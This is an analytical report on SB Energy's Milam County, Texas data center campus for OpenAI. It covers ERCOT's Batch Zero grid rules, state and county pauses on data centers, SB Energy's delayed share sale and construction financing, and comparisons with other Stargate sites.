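ERCOT sorts projects into three classes. "Base load" projects are far enough along to keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them. "Studied load" projects go through the new study and may get all the power they request, some of it, or none for now. Excluded projects have to wait for a later batch, and E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers* reported that they might wait years for new power lines.

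No public document gives the campus's class, and ERCOT treats customer-specific information as protected. In its planning guide, however, ERCOT (2026) lists the tests for base load. One route for a project that was not yet running by July 10, 2026, required:

- a complete and valid set of connection studies;
- orders for all equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive;
- a go-ahead for building the connection itself;
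- land rights and, for a developer, a customer contract lasting at least five years after the site reaches full demand;
- payment of direct connection costs, plus financial security for any wider upgrades.

SB Energy could easily meet the contract test with OpenAI's 15-year lease. It was well into construction by the deadline, so it had probably ordered its major equipment. Whether it met the study and security requirements is harder to judge. ERCOT's default security, for projects without a usable cost estimate, is $50,000 per megawatt, or about $53 million for a campus drawing 1,054 MW. SB Energy could presumably raise that for a project of this size.

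The first building is therefore likely to be base load. The second is less certain, because SB Energy may have made a separate request for it or may not have finished its studies in time. If either building is studied load, ERCOT would set its allocation in spring 2027 at the earliest, which is when OpenAI might want to install computers there.

#### Options for the campus's own power plants

Batch Zero also lets large users get more power by relying less on the grid. *ERCOT Approves Implementing New “Batch Zero Process” for Large Load Interconnections* (Wilson, Forbush and Grostefon, 2026) describes two ways to do this.

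The first is a private use network (the usual legal form for a private wire) with a limit on how much power it can take from the grid. ERCOT sets the limit by assuming that the network's own plants are switched off. If the limit were 600 MW and the campus needed 1,054 MW, SB Energy's plants would have to supply the other 454 MW at that moment. The network must correct any excess over the limit within one minute, or ERCOT can suspend part or all of it. A passing cloud could cause an excess, so a solar-powered campus would need batteries that respond immediately.

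This option would suit the campus if it kept the grid as a backup. But SB Energy had to choose the option by July 10, 2026, to use it in Batch Zero, and there are no reports that it did.

The second option is to let ERCOT control part of the campus's demand. OpenAI could then use more than its guaranteed amount of power when nearby lines had spare capacity, but would have to cut back when they did not. ERCOT does not promise that the extra power will ever be available, a serious drawback for a tenant paying rent on the whole building.

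### Hill County's moratorium

While ERCOT was rewriting its rules, opponents were trying to stop data centers locally. Texas counties, unlike cities, lack zoning powers. Nearly half of the state's planned data centers are outside cities, compared with only 12 percent of existing ones, according to *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026).

Hill County, in North Texas, tested those limits in May 2026 by approving a pause of up to one year, apparently the first by a Texas county. On May 27 the developer RCM Hill sued for $100 million in federal court, arguing that the county had exceeded its powers. The company said it had contracts to buy more than 800 acres and that the pause could keep it from meeting the state's requirements for a grid connection.

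The commissioners voted unanimously on June 4 to withdraw the moratorium. They replaced it with a checklist for developers, which County Judge Shane Brassell believed was legally sounder. He still called the moratorium a success because some less desirable projects had left.

Milam County has not attempted anything similar, and Hill County's experience suggests that an outright ban would have been difficult to defend.

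### The governor's pause

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, ordered the state pause. In 2025 he courted AI companies, but by the summer of 2026 he was facing a close election and growing opposition to data centers. On June 10 he directed the PUC to make data centers pay the full cost of their electric infrastructure (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026)).

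In an August 3 letter to the heads of the PUC and ERCOT, Abbott (2026) went further and ordered an audit of every data center going through ERCOT's connection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward." One reason he gave was that some data centers had failed to complete a PUC survey on their water and power use, which state law required.

The audit covers much of the information missing from public accounts of the Milam County campus. Developers have to report their tax breaks, annual and peak electricity use, on-site power plants, water sources, cooling systems and owners. Their answers would settle several questions about Burlington if the state published them. Besides SB Energy and OpenAI, Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara backed Abbott's approach, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026).

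ERCOT delayed Batch Zero because of the order, according to Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. It had planned to tell projects their class on August 7. The audit grew from as many as 300 projects in mid-August to more than 400 data centers in September (Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

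### What the pause meant for Milam County

Abbott's order did not stop construction at Burlington. His letter covered approvals to connect to the grid, although his press release said more loosely that no data center project could move forward until the audit was complete. SB Energy still listed the campus as under construction in late November.

The order could still have delayed switching on the campus. Large users can draw power only after ERCOT approves their *LLI Standalone Energization Request* (2025) form. SB Energy has not said whether it had this approval for the first building by August 3. If it did, the pause probably made little difference. If not, the building may have had to wait for the audit even if everything inside was ready.

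Abbott separately told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop approving permits for data centers. That could have affected backup generators or a gas plant at Burlington if SB Energy still needed air permits for them. It would not have affected work that already had its permits.

### What resumed in November

*Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that the environmental regulator had resumed its permit reviews by November 17, two weeks after Abbott lost the election. It is less clear whether ERCOT has resumed approving grid connections. *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026) reported that ERCOT had finished its audit, but Focal News is a small outlet, and a completed audit would not by itself show that ERCOT was approving connections again.

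Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, wants a new pause until Texas has laws to protect residents. At a press conference on November 5, she said "we need to stop what we are doing with data centers" (Quasim, 2026, *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion*). Her agenda also includes community input, union labor and an end to tax subsidies (Twin Cities News Talk, 2026, *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers*).

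It is uncertain how long Hinojosa's pause would last. Twin Cities News Talk reported that it would end when the legislature meets in January. She had called for a pause of that length in August, when Abbott could still have ordered it. But Texas normally inaugurates its governor about a week after the legislature meets, so a pause under her own authority would have to last into the session, and perhaps until lawmakers passed a bill.

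Her pledge concerns new projects, so the buildings already under construction at Burlington would probably be exempt. She has not said whether a half-built project without permission to draw power counts as new. SB Energy therefore has a strong reason to get any remaining approvals before she takes office.

A data center may be able to avoid a moratorium by building its own power plant. *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (Garcia, 2026) described SpaceX's plan for a data center with its own plant as "sidestepping" the moratorium. SB Energy could try the same at Burlington, but the campus would not have the grid as a backup.

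### Whether households will pay

Critics of the data center boom worry that Texas will build expensive power lines for projects that are never built, leaving households to pay for them. Utilities have proposed $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines, which would serve oil and gas operations as well as data centers. In late July, two senior Republicans, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and Senator Charles Schwertner, urged the PUC to reject the pending applications.

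If the 65 GW of large users that officials consider most likely all posted ERCOT's default security of $50,000 per megawatt, the total would be $3.25 billion, about a tenth of the cost of the lines. *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026) reports that the PUC also reduced developers' nonrefundable fees when it approved Batch Zero.

Another concern is how Texas divides the cost of its high-voltage network. It bases the charges on demand during four short periods, the monthly peaks from June to September. If the campus drew 1,054 MW in all four, it would bear a little over 1 percent of the statewide cost. If OpenAI correctly predicted those periods and shut down its computers during them, the campus could pay almost nothing for lines it used the rest of the year.

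Senate Bill 6 requires large users to contribute to the cost of connecting them to the grid, and sets a minimum network charge for those with their own power plants. The PUC must also review the four-period method and change its rules by December 31, 2026, so that network charges reflect costs fairly. Under Batch Zero, base load projects without an earlier agreement must pay all their direct connection costs.

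Large users can lower other customers' bills. Much of the cost of a power network is fixed, so a data center that pays its full share for 15 years leaves less for everyone else to cover. The $50,000 per megawatt is only security, not the total a large user will pay.

This argument is convincing for a campus that opens on schedule and runs for decades. It is weaker for a data center that closes early or is never built, because other customers would have to pay for the lines left behind. The Milam County campus is relatively safe because it has a signed tenant and buildings already going up, although it depends heavily on OpenAI's finances. Households face a bigger risk from the other projects in the queue and from whatever the PUC decides about network charges.

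### Whether the grid will stay reliable

Rapid growth in demand is the first reason to worry about blackouts. In April, ERCOT's preliminary forecast put future peak demand at 367,790 MW, more than four times the record (ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*). Even a small fraction of that growth would require many new power plants, and if investors build too few, Texas can import very little power to cover the shortage.

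Adrian Shelley of the consumer group Public Citizen called Abbott's audit "another Band-Aid" and told Webb that the state had welcomed companies first and put off protecting Texans.

Supporters of the new rules reply that ERCOT will connect large users only where the network can handle them, and can cut their power in an emergency. Cutting off the campus at full load would quickly free about 1 GW. The audit may also help ERCOT replace its inflated forecast with one that investors can use to plan new power plants.

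These protections are real but limited. Batch Zero mainly tests whether power lines can carry electricity to large users, not whether Texas will have enough plants to generate it. Emergency cuts can prevent a blackout during a short crisis but cannot make up for a lasting shortage of power. For the Milam County campus, the most useful protection would be the new generation and storage that SB Energy has promised, if they can deliver power on winter nights.

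## How SB Energy is paying for construction

SB Energy has to pay for the Milam County buildings before OpenAI owes any rent on them. The spending plans in its prospectus suggest that the campus will cost SB Energy about $15 billion, but the company had only about $1 billion of freely usable cash at the end of September 2026. No published account identifies a construction loan for the campus. SB Energy plans to sell shares to the public, but the sale has been delayed since September and was still pending when the company last amended its prospectus, on November 19.

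### The share sale from May to December

SB Energy filed its prospectus confidentially on May 22, according to Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files for an estimated $5 billion* (2026). A confidential filing lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, raise problems before investors see the prospectus.

SB Energy made the prospectus public on September 1. It planned to list on Nasdaq under the ticker SBE, with J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Mizuho leading the sale, according to SoftBank Group's *SB Energy Announces Public Filing of Registration Statement* (2026). SoftBank did not give a price or number of shares. Press reports said SB Energy aimed to raise $5 billion to $7 billion, according to Latitude Media, and might seek a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.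 At that valuation, it would be selling roughly a tenth of the company.

SB Energy had hoped to list its shares as early as September. Companies usually start their roadshow, the meetings where they pitch shares to investors, about two weeks after filing publicly. SB Energy instead filed an amendment on September 21. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to start the roadshow once the SEC finished its review, according to 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼*.

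On October 22, The Information reported that SB Energy might delay its IPO until December or 2027. 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest available account of that report. Banks had valued SB Energy at about $60 billion, and investors balked because that value depended on revenue from data centers that were not yet running. The market had also turned against similar companies, and Firmus, an Australian cloud provider, withdrew its own share sale that month. SB Energy's executives thought they might go ahead in December if shares in the AI company Anthropic, which was due to list in November, did well.

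The November 19 amendment added SB Energy's accounts up to September 30. US rules generally prevent a company from selling shares on accounts more than about four and a half months old, so the June figures in the original prospectus had just become too old to use. The September accounts should allow a sale until about mid-February 2027. There are no reports of a price range or a roadshow since the amendment, and SB Energy would have to start marketing the shares almost immediately to sell them this year.

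### Nvidia's $3 billion

Nvidia is also investing in SB Energy. Kirkland & Ellis announced a $1.5 billion investment in August, and the November filing describes a $3 billion commitment, according to Quartr. Half of the $3 billion is a private placement, a sale of shares directly to Nvidia at the same time as the public sale. The other half is a prepaid forward, in which Nvidia pays in advance for shares it will receive later.

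A delay to the public sale would therefore also hold up at least $1.5 billion from Nvidia. It is unclear whether Nvidia has already paid for the prepaid forward. SB Energy can use the whole $3 billion for general corporate purposes, so some of it could go to Milam County. Nvidia's guarantee, by contrast, covers only the Ohio campus.

### SB Energy's accounts

The table shows the company's position in the November filing, as Quartr summarizes it.

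| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted cash, September 30, 2026 | $996.7 million |
| Restricted cash, September 30, 2026 | $1.156 billion |
| Total debt, September 30, 2026 | $4.6 billion |
| Debt due within a year | $1.2 billion |
| Revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $177.1 million |
| Net loss, first nine months of 2026 | $1.914 billion |
| Planned spending over about six years | $176 billion |

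SB Energy has more debt due within a year than unrestricted cash, so it will probably have to refinance some of that debt or raise money elsewhere. Restricted cash is money set aside for a particular purpose, often under a loan agreement. Some of SB Energy's restricted cash may be unspent money from the bonds for Cosmos, the Austin data center, and the company could not freely move that money to Milam County.

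Most of the loss did not use cash. Changes in the value of warrants account for $1.203 billion of it and share-based pay for $593.6 million, leaving $117.3 million. This remainder is the best available measure of the business's own performance, although it may include interest and is not strictly an operating loss. SB Energy also lost $738 million in 2025, after a profit of $106.1 million in 2024. It issued OpenAI's warrants in January 2026, so they did not contribute to the 2025 loss.

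Nearly all of SB Energy's revenue comes from selling power. Revenue grew by 66.4 percent in the first half of 2026, BNN Bloomberg reported, but by only 8 percent over the first nine months. Subtracting the first-half revenue from the nine-month total leaves about $38 million for the third quarter, less than half the roughly $81 million of a year earlier. The drop is odd for a solar company because the third quarter includes two of the sunniest months. SB Energy may have changed how it classifies some revenue, but published accounts do not explain the drop.

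SB Energy still had no data center in operation in November. Kotak Neo's *SB Energy Files For US IPO, Eyes Nasdaq Listing* reported from the prospectus that the company's near-term revenue, project financing and development plans are closely linked to OpenAI's performance under its lease.

### Who is paying for the Milam County buildings

Of the $176 billion in planned spending, $173 billion is for data centers. That averages $19.7 million per megawatt across SB Energy's 8,803 MW of contracted IT capacity, close to the $20 million per megawatt it borrowed for Cosmos. At that average, the 753 MW in Milam County would cost about $14.8 billion, not counting OpenAI's servers and chips. The actual cost could be quite different because the average mostly reflects the Ohio campus, which has 91 percent of the capacity.

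By January, SB Energy had raised $1.8 billion from OpenAI, SoftBank and Ares. It could have spent some of that on the Burlington campus, but the total is only about an eighth of the campus's estimated cost. OpenAI does not appear to be paying for construction as a tenant.

Debt must cover most of the rest, and SB Energy had apparently borrowed little of it by the fall. In May 2026, seven months after construction began, Milbank described the $999 million Cosmos bonds as SB Energy's largest project financing to date, so the company had no billion-dollar loan for Milam County then. By the end of September it owed $4.6 billion in total, including the Cosmos bonds and presumably loans on its solar farms. Even if all of that debt except the Cosmos bonds had gone to Milam County, it would have covered only about a quarter of the cost.

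SB Energy could still have a large construction loan that it has barely used. Banks often commit the full amount at the start and pay it out as work proceeds, and only the part already paid out counts as debt.

SB Energy wrote in its request for federal help with permits in Ohio that it had raised more than $17 billion from over 25 banks and other lenders, including JPMorgan, MUFG, Deutsche Bank and Santander. That is nearly four times its current debt, so the figure presumably includes loans it has repaid or not yet drawn. No reports link any of these lenders to the Milam County campus.

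The November filing also mentions about $473 million of loans called the Hickory Facilities, which SB Energy plans to repay by borrowing from another credit facility rather than with money from the share sale. The available summary does not give the loans' purpose, and their similarity in size to the $470 million cost in the first building's registration is probably a coincidence.

SB Energy may intend to finance Milam County the way Cosmos was financed. Cosmos began with a bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing to start work before permanent financing is ready. Part of the proceeds from the later sale of the bonds repaid that loan, according to Cahill (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale.

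### Why lenders care about OpenAI's credit

A developer usually borrows for a data center through a separate company that owns only that building. If the project fails, the lenders can take the building but generally not the developer's other property, so they depend on the tenant's ability to pay rent for many years. If the tenant's finances are weak, lenders charge a higher interest rate, lend less or require a financially stronger party to guarantee the payments.

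The Cosmos bonds pay 8.875 percent interest, or about $89 million a year. The SoftBank affiliate that leases the building should pay an average of about $167 million a year in rent, nearly twice the interest. Even so, investors treated the bonds as high-yield debt, the riskier class. The bonds are due in 2031, roughly a decade before the 15-year lease ends, so SB Energy will have to refinance them at the interest rates available then.

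The interest rate matters even more in Milam County because the sums are much larger. The table shows what SB Energy would owe if it borrowed the full $14.8 billion at three recent rates. The SoftBank and CoreWeave rates come from 金融界. OpenAI's rent would be between $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion a year, according to the earlier estimates.

| Interest rate | Source of the rate | First year's interest | Yearly payment to clear the loan in 15 years |
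|---|---|---|---|
| 8.875% | Cosmos bonds, May 2026 | $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 9.75% | SoftBank dollar bonds, September 2026 | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 15.76% | Market yield on a CoreWeave bond, October 2026 | $2.3 billion | $2.6 billion |

At the Cosmos rate, the rent would slightly more than cover the loan payments. At the CoreWeave rate, even the higher rent estimate would not cover them. SB Energy will probably not borrow the whole cost, which would reduce the payments, but the calculation also leaves out interest during construction.

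Other developers have brought in a company with stronger credit to reassure lenders. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) describes a $16 billion package for a Texas site in which Google backs the senior debt, the loans repaid first. Those lenders can rely on Google's credit as well as Anthropic's. In Milam County, the only reported guarantee comes from OpenAI's own group. Lenders there are likely to want at least the Cosmos rate unless SoftBank or another company adds a guarantee.

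### What happens if SB Energy is late or OpenAI defaults

Published accounts of the prospectus include SB Energy's general warnings to investors, but not the penalties for late delivery or the company's rights if OpenAI defaults.

Data center leases commonly give the tenant free rent for each day of delay and let the tenant cancel if the landlord misses a final deadline. Construction loans have deadlines too. If the Milam County agreements follow this pattern, a long delay could put SB Energy in default on its loans just as OpenAI gained the right to cancel its lease.

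If OpenAI defaulted after moving in, SB Energy would still owe interest while it pursued the guarantor and looked for another tenant. If SB Energy had borrowed the full cost at the Cosmos rate, one year's interest would exceed all the unrestricted cash it had in September. If it couldn't pay, the lenders could take over the campus.

### Whether signed leases make the spending financeable

SB Energy has $439 billion of expected revenue from signed contracts, about two and a half times its planned spending. It argues that lenders will lend against such contracts. The Cosmos financing supports this, since investors bought nearly $1 billion of bonds for a building that had a tenant but was not yet earning rent. The Milam County campus also has a signed tenant, but it needs about 15 times as much money.

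The investors who balked at a $60 billion valuation had a reasonable objection. 金融界 calculated that this was more than 200 times SB Energy's annual revenue, although the comparison is a little unfair because the revenue comes from solar farms and the valuation from data centers. The bigger problem is that only about a tenth of the data center contract revenue will arrive within six years, according to a Reuters Breakingviews analysis cited in the same article. That would be about $43 billion, while SB Energy plans to spend $173 billion on data centers over roughly the same period. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply the remaining $130 billion and wait for a return.

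The objection is much weaker for Milam County alone, because its first rent could arrive in 2027 and the estimated rent over 15 years is about two to two and a half times the estimated cost. Lenders also don't need to agree that SB Energy is worth $60 billion, since they get paid before shareholders do. A bank could reasonably lend against the OpenAI lease even if a fund manager refused to buy the shares.

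### What a longer delay would mean for the campus

A further delay of the share sale would mainly threaten the Ohio campus. The Information reported that SB Energy wanted to use the proceeds for that campus, which would cost about $157 billion at the average rate above. Even $7 billion from the sale would cover less than 5 percent of that, but it would give lenders some protection, since shareholders absorb losses first. SB Energy has not started building in Ohio and could postpone the work.

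According to Quartr, the prospectus lets SB Energy spend the money on data centers and power projects generally, not just in Ohio, and gives priority to projects it has already committed to if it raises less than it hopes. The Milam County campus should be one of these, because it has a signed lease and buildings under construction.

SB Energy has to pay contractors in Milam County now, so if it ran short of cash in early 2027, when $1.2 billion of debt falls due, the shortage would affect Burlington before Ohio. It could borrow more or ask SoftBank for help, but SoftBank has its own bills to pay. 金融界 reported that SoftBank raised about $11.1 billion from bonds in September, largely to pay for its investment in OpenAI.

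A delay of a few months in the share sale would therefore probably not stop work on the campus. The second building is at greater risk than the first because it started later and presumably needs more of the remaining money. Losing access to affordable loans would threaten both buildings much more than a late share sale, because the campus needs far more debt than the sale could replace.

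## The campus among OpenAI's other sites

The Milam County campus has the lowest estimated power use of the six large Stargate sites under way in the United States in April 2026. OpenAI has since added two much bigger campuses, in Ohio and Georgia. Milam County was the first Stargate site that OpenAI leased directly from the developer rather than through Oracle. It will also be the first large data center that SB Energy has delivered.

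### The sites in December 2026

Epoch AI reviewed seven Stargate sites in April and put their combined facility power at over 9 GW, comparable to New York City's peak demand. Only Abilene was running, at about half its planned size. The table updates that review and adds the two newer campuses. The dates in the construction column show how recent the evidence is.

| Site | Developer | IT capacity | Facility power | Power source | Chip owner | State of construction | Expected completion |
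|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Not given | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | Oracle | Operating at scale (July 2026) | Q3 2026 (April forecast) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 1.4 GW | About 2 GW | On-site gas | Oracle | Well under way (October 2026) | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Not given | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Oracle | Foundations (February 2026) | Q4 2028 |
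| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 0.753 GW | 1.05 GW estimated, 1.2 GW announced | New plants of unknown type, probably with grid | Unknown (OpenAI supplies the chips) | Under construction, nothing operating (November 2026) | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Not given | 1.3 GW | Grid | Oracle | Foundations (February 2026) | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Not given | 1.4 GW | Grid | Oracle | Foundations (March 2026) | Q4 2028 |
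| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Not given | Under 0.3 GW | Probably grid | SoftBank | Some land cleared (February 2026) | Unknown |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | 8 GW | 10 GW | Grid, with new gas plants | Unknown (Nvidia supplies the equipment) | Not started (November 2026) | In phases, 2028 to 2032 |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | Not given | 3.2 GW | Grid | Unknown | Planned (November 2026) | In phases, 2028 to 2032 |

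The satellite images of the New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan sites are about nine or ten months old, so construction there has almost certainly moved past the foundation stage. Epoch AI inferred the Oracle and SoftBank entries under "chip owner" from 2025 announcements.

Together the nine campuses would draw about 22.5 GW. Milam County's share of the total has fallen from about 13 percent in April to about 5 percent. The table leaves out campuses that Microsoft builds for OpenAI, including one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, that OpenAI mentioned in January. OpenAI did not use the Stargate name when it announced the Pike County lease, so whether that campus belongs to Stargate depends partly on how the program is defined.

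Press reports sometimes overstate how much SB Energy is building for OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) describes all of SB Energy's three campuses as OpenAI projects, but the prospectus, as quoted by Four Points News, names SoftBank as the customer at Cosmos. The article also gives the two Texas campuses a combined capacity of 1.59 GW. That is about twice the IT capacity SB Energy now reports for them, and more than the 1.27 GW total of Milam County's announced 1.2 GW and Cosmos's 70 MW. The figure may include later phases at Cosmos.

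### The sites where Oracle is in the middle

At most Stargate sites, OpenAI is Oracle's customer and Oracle deals with the developer. In Abilene, for example, Crusoe builds the data centers, and Oracle leases them, installs the chips and runs the machines through its cloud business. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, much as other companies pay for cloud services.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of further capacity. OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years, which averages more than $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt each year. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* cites a lower figure from The Wall Street Journal of $30 billion a year, or just under $7 billion per gigawatt.

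By the earlier estimates, the Milam County rent would be roughly $2 billion a year per gigawatt of facility power. OpenAI would pay SB Energy between a third and a seventh of what it pays Oracle for a site of the same size. Oracle's price also covers the chips and the people who run them, both of which OpenAI has to arrange itself at Burlington, so most of the difference is not a saving.

### What OpenAI gains and risks by leasing directly

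The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists Kaylen Bushell of OpenAI as the tenant of the first Burlington building. SB Energy builds the facility to OpenAI's design and runs it, and OpenAI occupies it.

This saves OpenAI whatever profit Oracle would have made. It also gives OpenAI more say over the hardware. OpenAI has agreements for AMD chips and custom Broadcom hardware, and it can plan the cooling, wiring and layout of its own building around whichever chips it chooses. If the design works, SB Energy can build it again elsewhere, which should be faster and cheaper than starting over with each developer. Having another source of computing power should also help OpenAI negotiate with Oracle.

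In return, OpenAI takes on several risks that Oracle carries at the other sites. The Burlington leases run for 15 years, three times the period OpenAI gave for its Oracle spending. If OpenAI needed less computing in 2035, Oracle would have to find another use for its buildings, but OpenAI would still owe rent at Burlington.

OpenAI also has to buy or rent the equipment, which would probably cost at least $14 billion by the earlier estimates. Chips age much faster than buildings, so OpenAI would probably have to replace them at least once during the lease.

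It could also be harder to decide who is responsible for a fault. If a hall keeps overheating, SB Energy could blame the servers and OpenAI could blame the cooling. At Abilene, Oracle is responsible to OpenAI for the whole service.

Leasing directly is better for OpenAI if it keeps growing and can raise the money for chips. If it grows more slowly than expected, it would be better off renting cloud capacity with shorter commitments.

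In Georgia, OpenAI is designing and developing the campus itself, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). The project has four buildings on 1,400 acres. County leaders value it at $20 billion, while Sachin Katti, who oversees OpenAI's computing strategy, expects it to cost more than $30 billion. Even the higher figure presumably excludes most of the cost of the chips, since Epoch AI expects the much smaller Milam County campus to cost $32.5 billion including chips.

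The Milam County campus is thus a middle step between buying computing from Oracle and building alone. OpenAI has not yet completed the move to building alone. BTW Media's *OpenAI plans 3.2GW Georgia data centre campus* reported that the financing, construction phases and operating model for the Georgia campus were still unsettled.

### The dropped expansion at Abilene and the small role for Lordstown

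OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. By April 2026 it had dropped the idea and decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft had joined Crusoe to develop the adjacent 900 MW site.

This is mixed news for SB Energy's lenders, because OpenAI abandoned an Abilene expansion it had publicly discussed, but Microsoft quickly took its place. If OpenAI ever left Burlington, SB Energy would hope for a similar replacement. OpenAI is more committed in Milam County than it apparently was to the Abilene expansion, because it has signed leases for both buildings.

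Lordstown, the other SoftBank site announced in September 2025, has become less important. Five months after SoftBank reported breaking ground on a data center there, Epoch AI saw some cleared land but no large-scale data center construction. The site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn make AI servers and data center equipment. The village of Lordstown has also banned future data centers.

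OpenAI may have lost interest in Lordstown early. In its January 2026 community pledge, it listed Stargate sites under development in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, but none in Ohio. That left Milam County as the only SoftBank site on the list.

### Gas in Shackelford County

Vantage's Frontier campus in Shackelford County is the most useful comparison for Milam County. Both campuses are in Texas, OpenAI will use both, and construction began in the same quarter, but Vantage chose gas power for Frontier.

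On November 19, 2026, Texas allowed the power company VoltaGrid to install 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW at Frontier, according to Thomas (2026) in the newsletter of the project directory Cleanview. An earlier permit covered 210 engines totaling 709 MW, about a third of the 2 GW that Epoch AI expects the campus to draw. The new total exceeds that expected draw by nearly 30 percent, which would let VoltaGrid repair some engines while the campus runs at full power.

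Gas solves two problems that SB Energy still faces at Burlington. Gas engines can run through a cloudy winter week, and a campus that makes all its own power does not have to wait for ERCOT's approval. But the engines emit pollution, including large and steady amounts of carbon dioxide, for as long as the campus operates.

The permit also gives Frontier some political protection. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, has said she cannot stop data centers that already have permits, Thomas reported. SB Energy has not announced an air permit for a power plant at Burlington. If it later decided it needed gas, it would probably have to apply under a governor who wants to pause such projects.

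Residents may not get much warning of a change like that. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* found that Texas was letting AI data centers start up new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review. In late March, Floodlight reporters used a thermal camera to film one of the ten gas turbines at Abilene running.

### The Ohio lease

On August 17, OpenAI announced that it would lease about 8 GW of IT capacity from SB Energy at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, beside a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. As in Milam County, SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus.

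The Milam County campus, at 753 MW, is 9.4 percent of the size of the 8 GW Ohio lease. The first phase in Ohio, which OpenAI (2026) expects to be available in 2028, is 800 MW, about as much as the entire Milam County campus. To finish by 2032, SB Energy would then have to deliver the remaining 7.2 GW in four years, an average of 1.8 GW of IT capacity a year, which is more than twice the capacity of the Milam County campus.

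The first 800 MW can rely largely on the existing lines of the utility AEP. Any capacity beyond that needs new power plants and transmission lines. Bloomberg reported that SB Energy announced plans in February for a 9.2 GW gas plant costing about $33 billion. SiliconANGLE puts the cost of the new lines at $4.2 billion. OpenAI said that development depends on the infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing being in place.

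OpenAI will start paying rent in Ohio only as SB Energy completes capacity and makes it available. A delay would therefore leave OpenAI short of computing power, but it would not owe rent on the unfinished capacity.

Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion covers the first 4.25 GW of IT capacity, or about $25 million per megawatt. SB Energy expects to spend about $20 million per megawatt on its data centers. On paper, the guarantee could therefore cover the full average cost of the buildings, which is why it matters so much to lenders.

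Nvidia can choose whether to guarantee the rest of the campus, about 3.75 GW according to Kirkland & Ellis. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, SiliconANGLE reported. At the first guarantee's rate per megawatt, the second would be worth about $93 billion, which very few companies could offer.

### What the Milam County campus can prove

OpenAI signed the Ohio lease, for ten times as much capacity, while the Milam County campus was still under construction and SB Energy had yet to show it could finish a data center. OpenAI may have been impressed by the construction and by the people at Studio 151, but there are other explanations. It expected to need far more computing power, few developers could offer 8 GW in one place, and the warrants gave it a stake in SB Energy's growth.

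The two companies have agreed on a design, signed a lease and put up steel within six months of clearing the land, but SB Energy has not yet shown that it can keep tens of thousands of chips cooled and powered without interruption.

Abilene is a fair benchmark for construction speed. Crusoe started building there in the second quarter of 2024, Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and OpenAI was running early workloads by late September, 15 to 18 months after construction began. SB Energy began clearing land at Burlington on September 27, 2025, so to match Abilene's pace, OpenAI would need to be running computers there by about March 2027. This is possible, given that SB Energy expected its first data center rent at Cosmos in late 2026, but it leaves little time to absorb delays in transformer delivery or grid approval.

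If the Burlington campus succeeds, OpenAI would learn a good deal about the first phase in Ohio, which is about the same size and also uses closed-loop cooling. Workers who had already built OpenAI's design would know which parts of it cause problems. OpenAI would learn much less about the later phases, which depend on gas plants that another SoftBank affiliate is supposed to develop.

A failure in Milam County would hurt SB Energy more than OpenAI. OpenAI could still use Abilene and the other Oracle sites, and it owes nothing in Ohio until the space is ready. SB Energy has only one other data center customer, its parent, and would have to ask lenders for well over $100 billion after mishandling a much smaller project.

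### OpenAI's promises to host communities

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI published promises to the places that host its data centers, which it had started calling "compute campuses." Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data center construction, and voters had approved dozens of local and state measures against such projects, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. OpenAI also faced protests over its own sites, including one in July against the campus in Saline, Michigan, pictured in Sataua (2026), *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*.

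OpenAI's motive was partly practical. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had told Axios that companies would get approvals only by "doing right by these communities" (*OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*, 2026).

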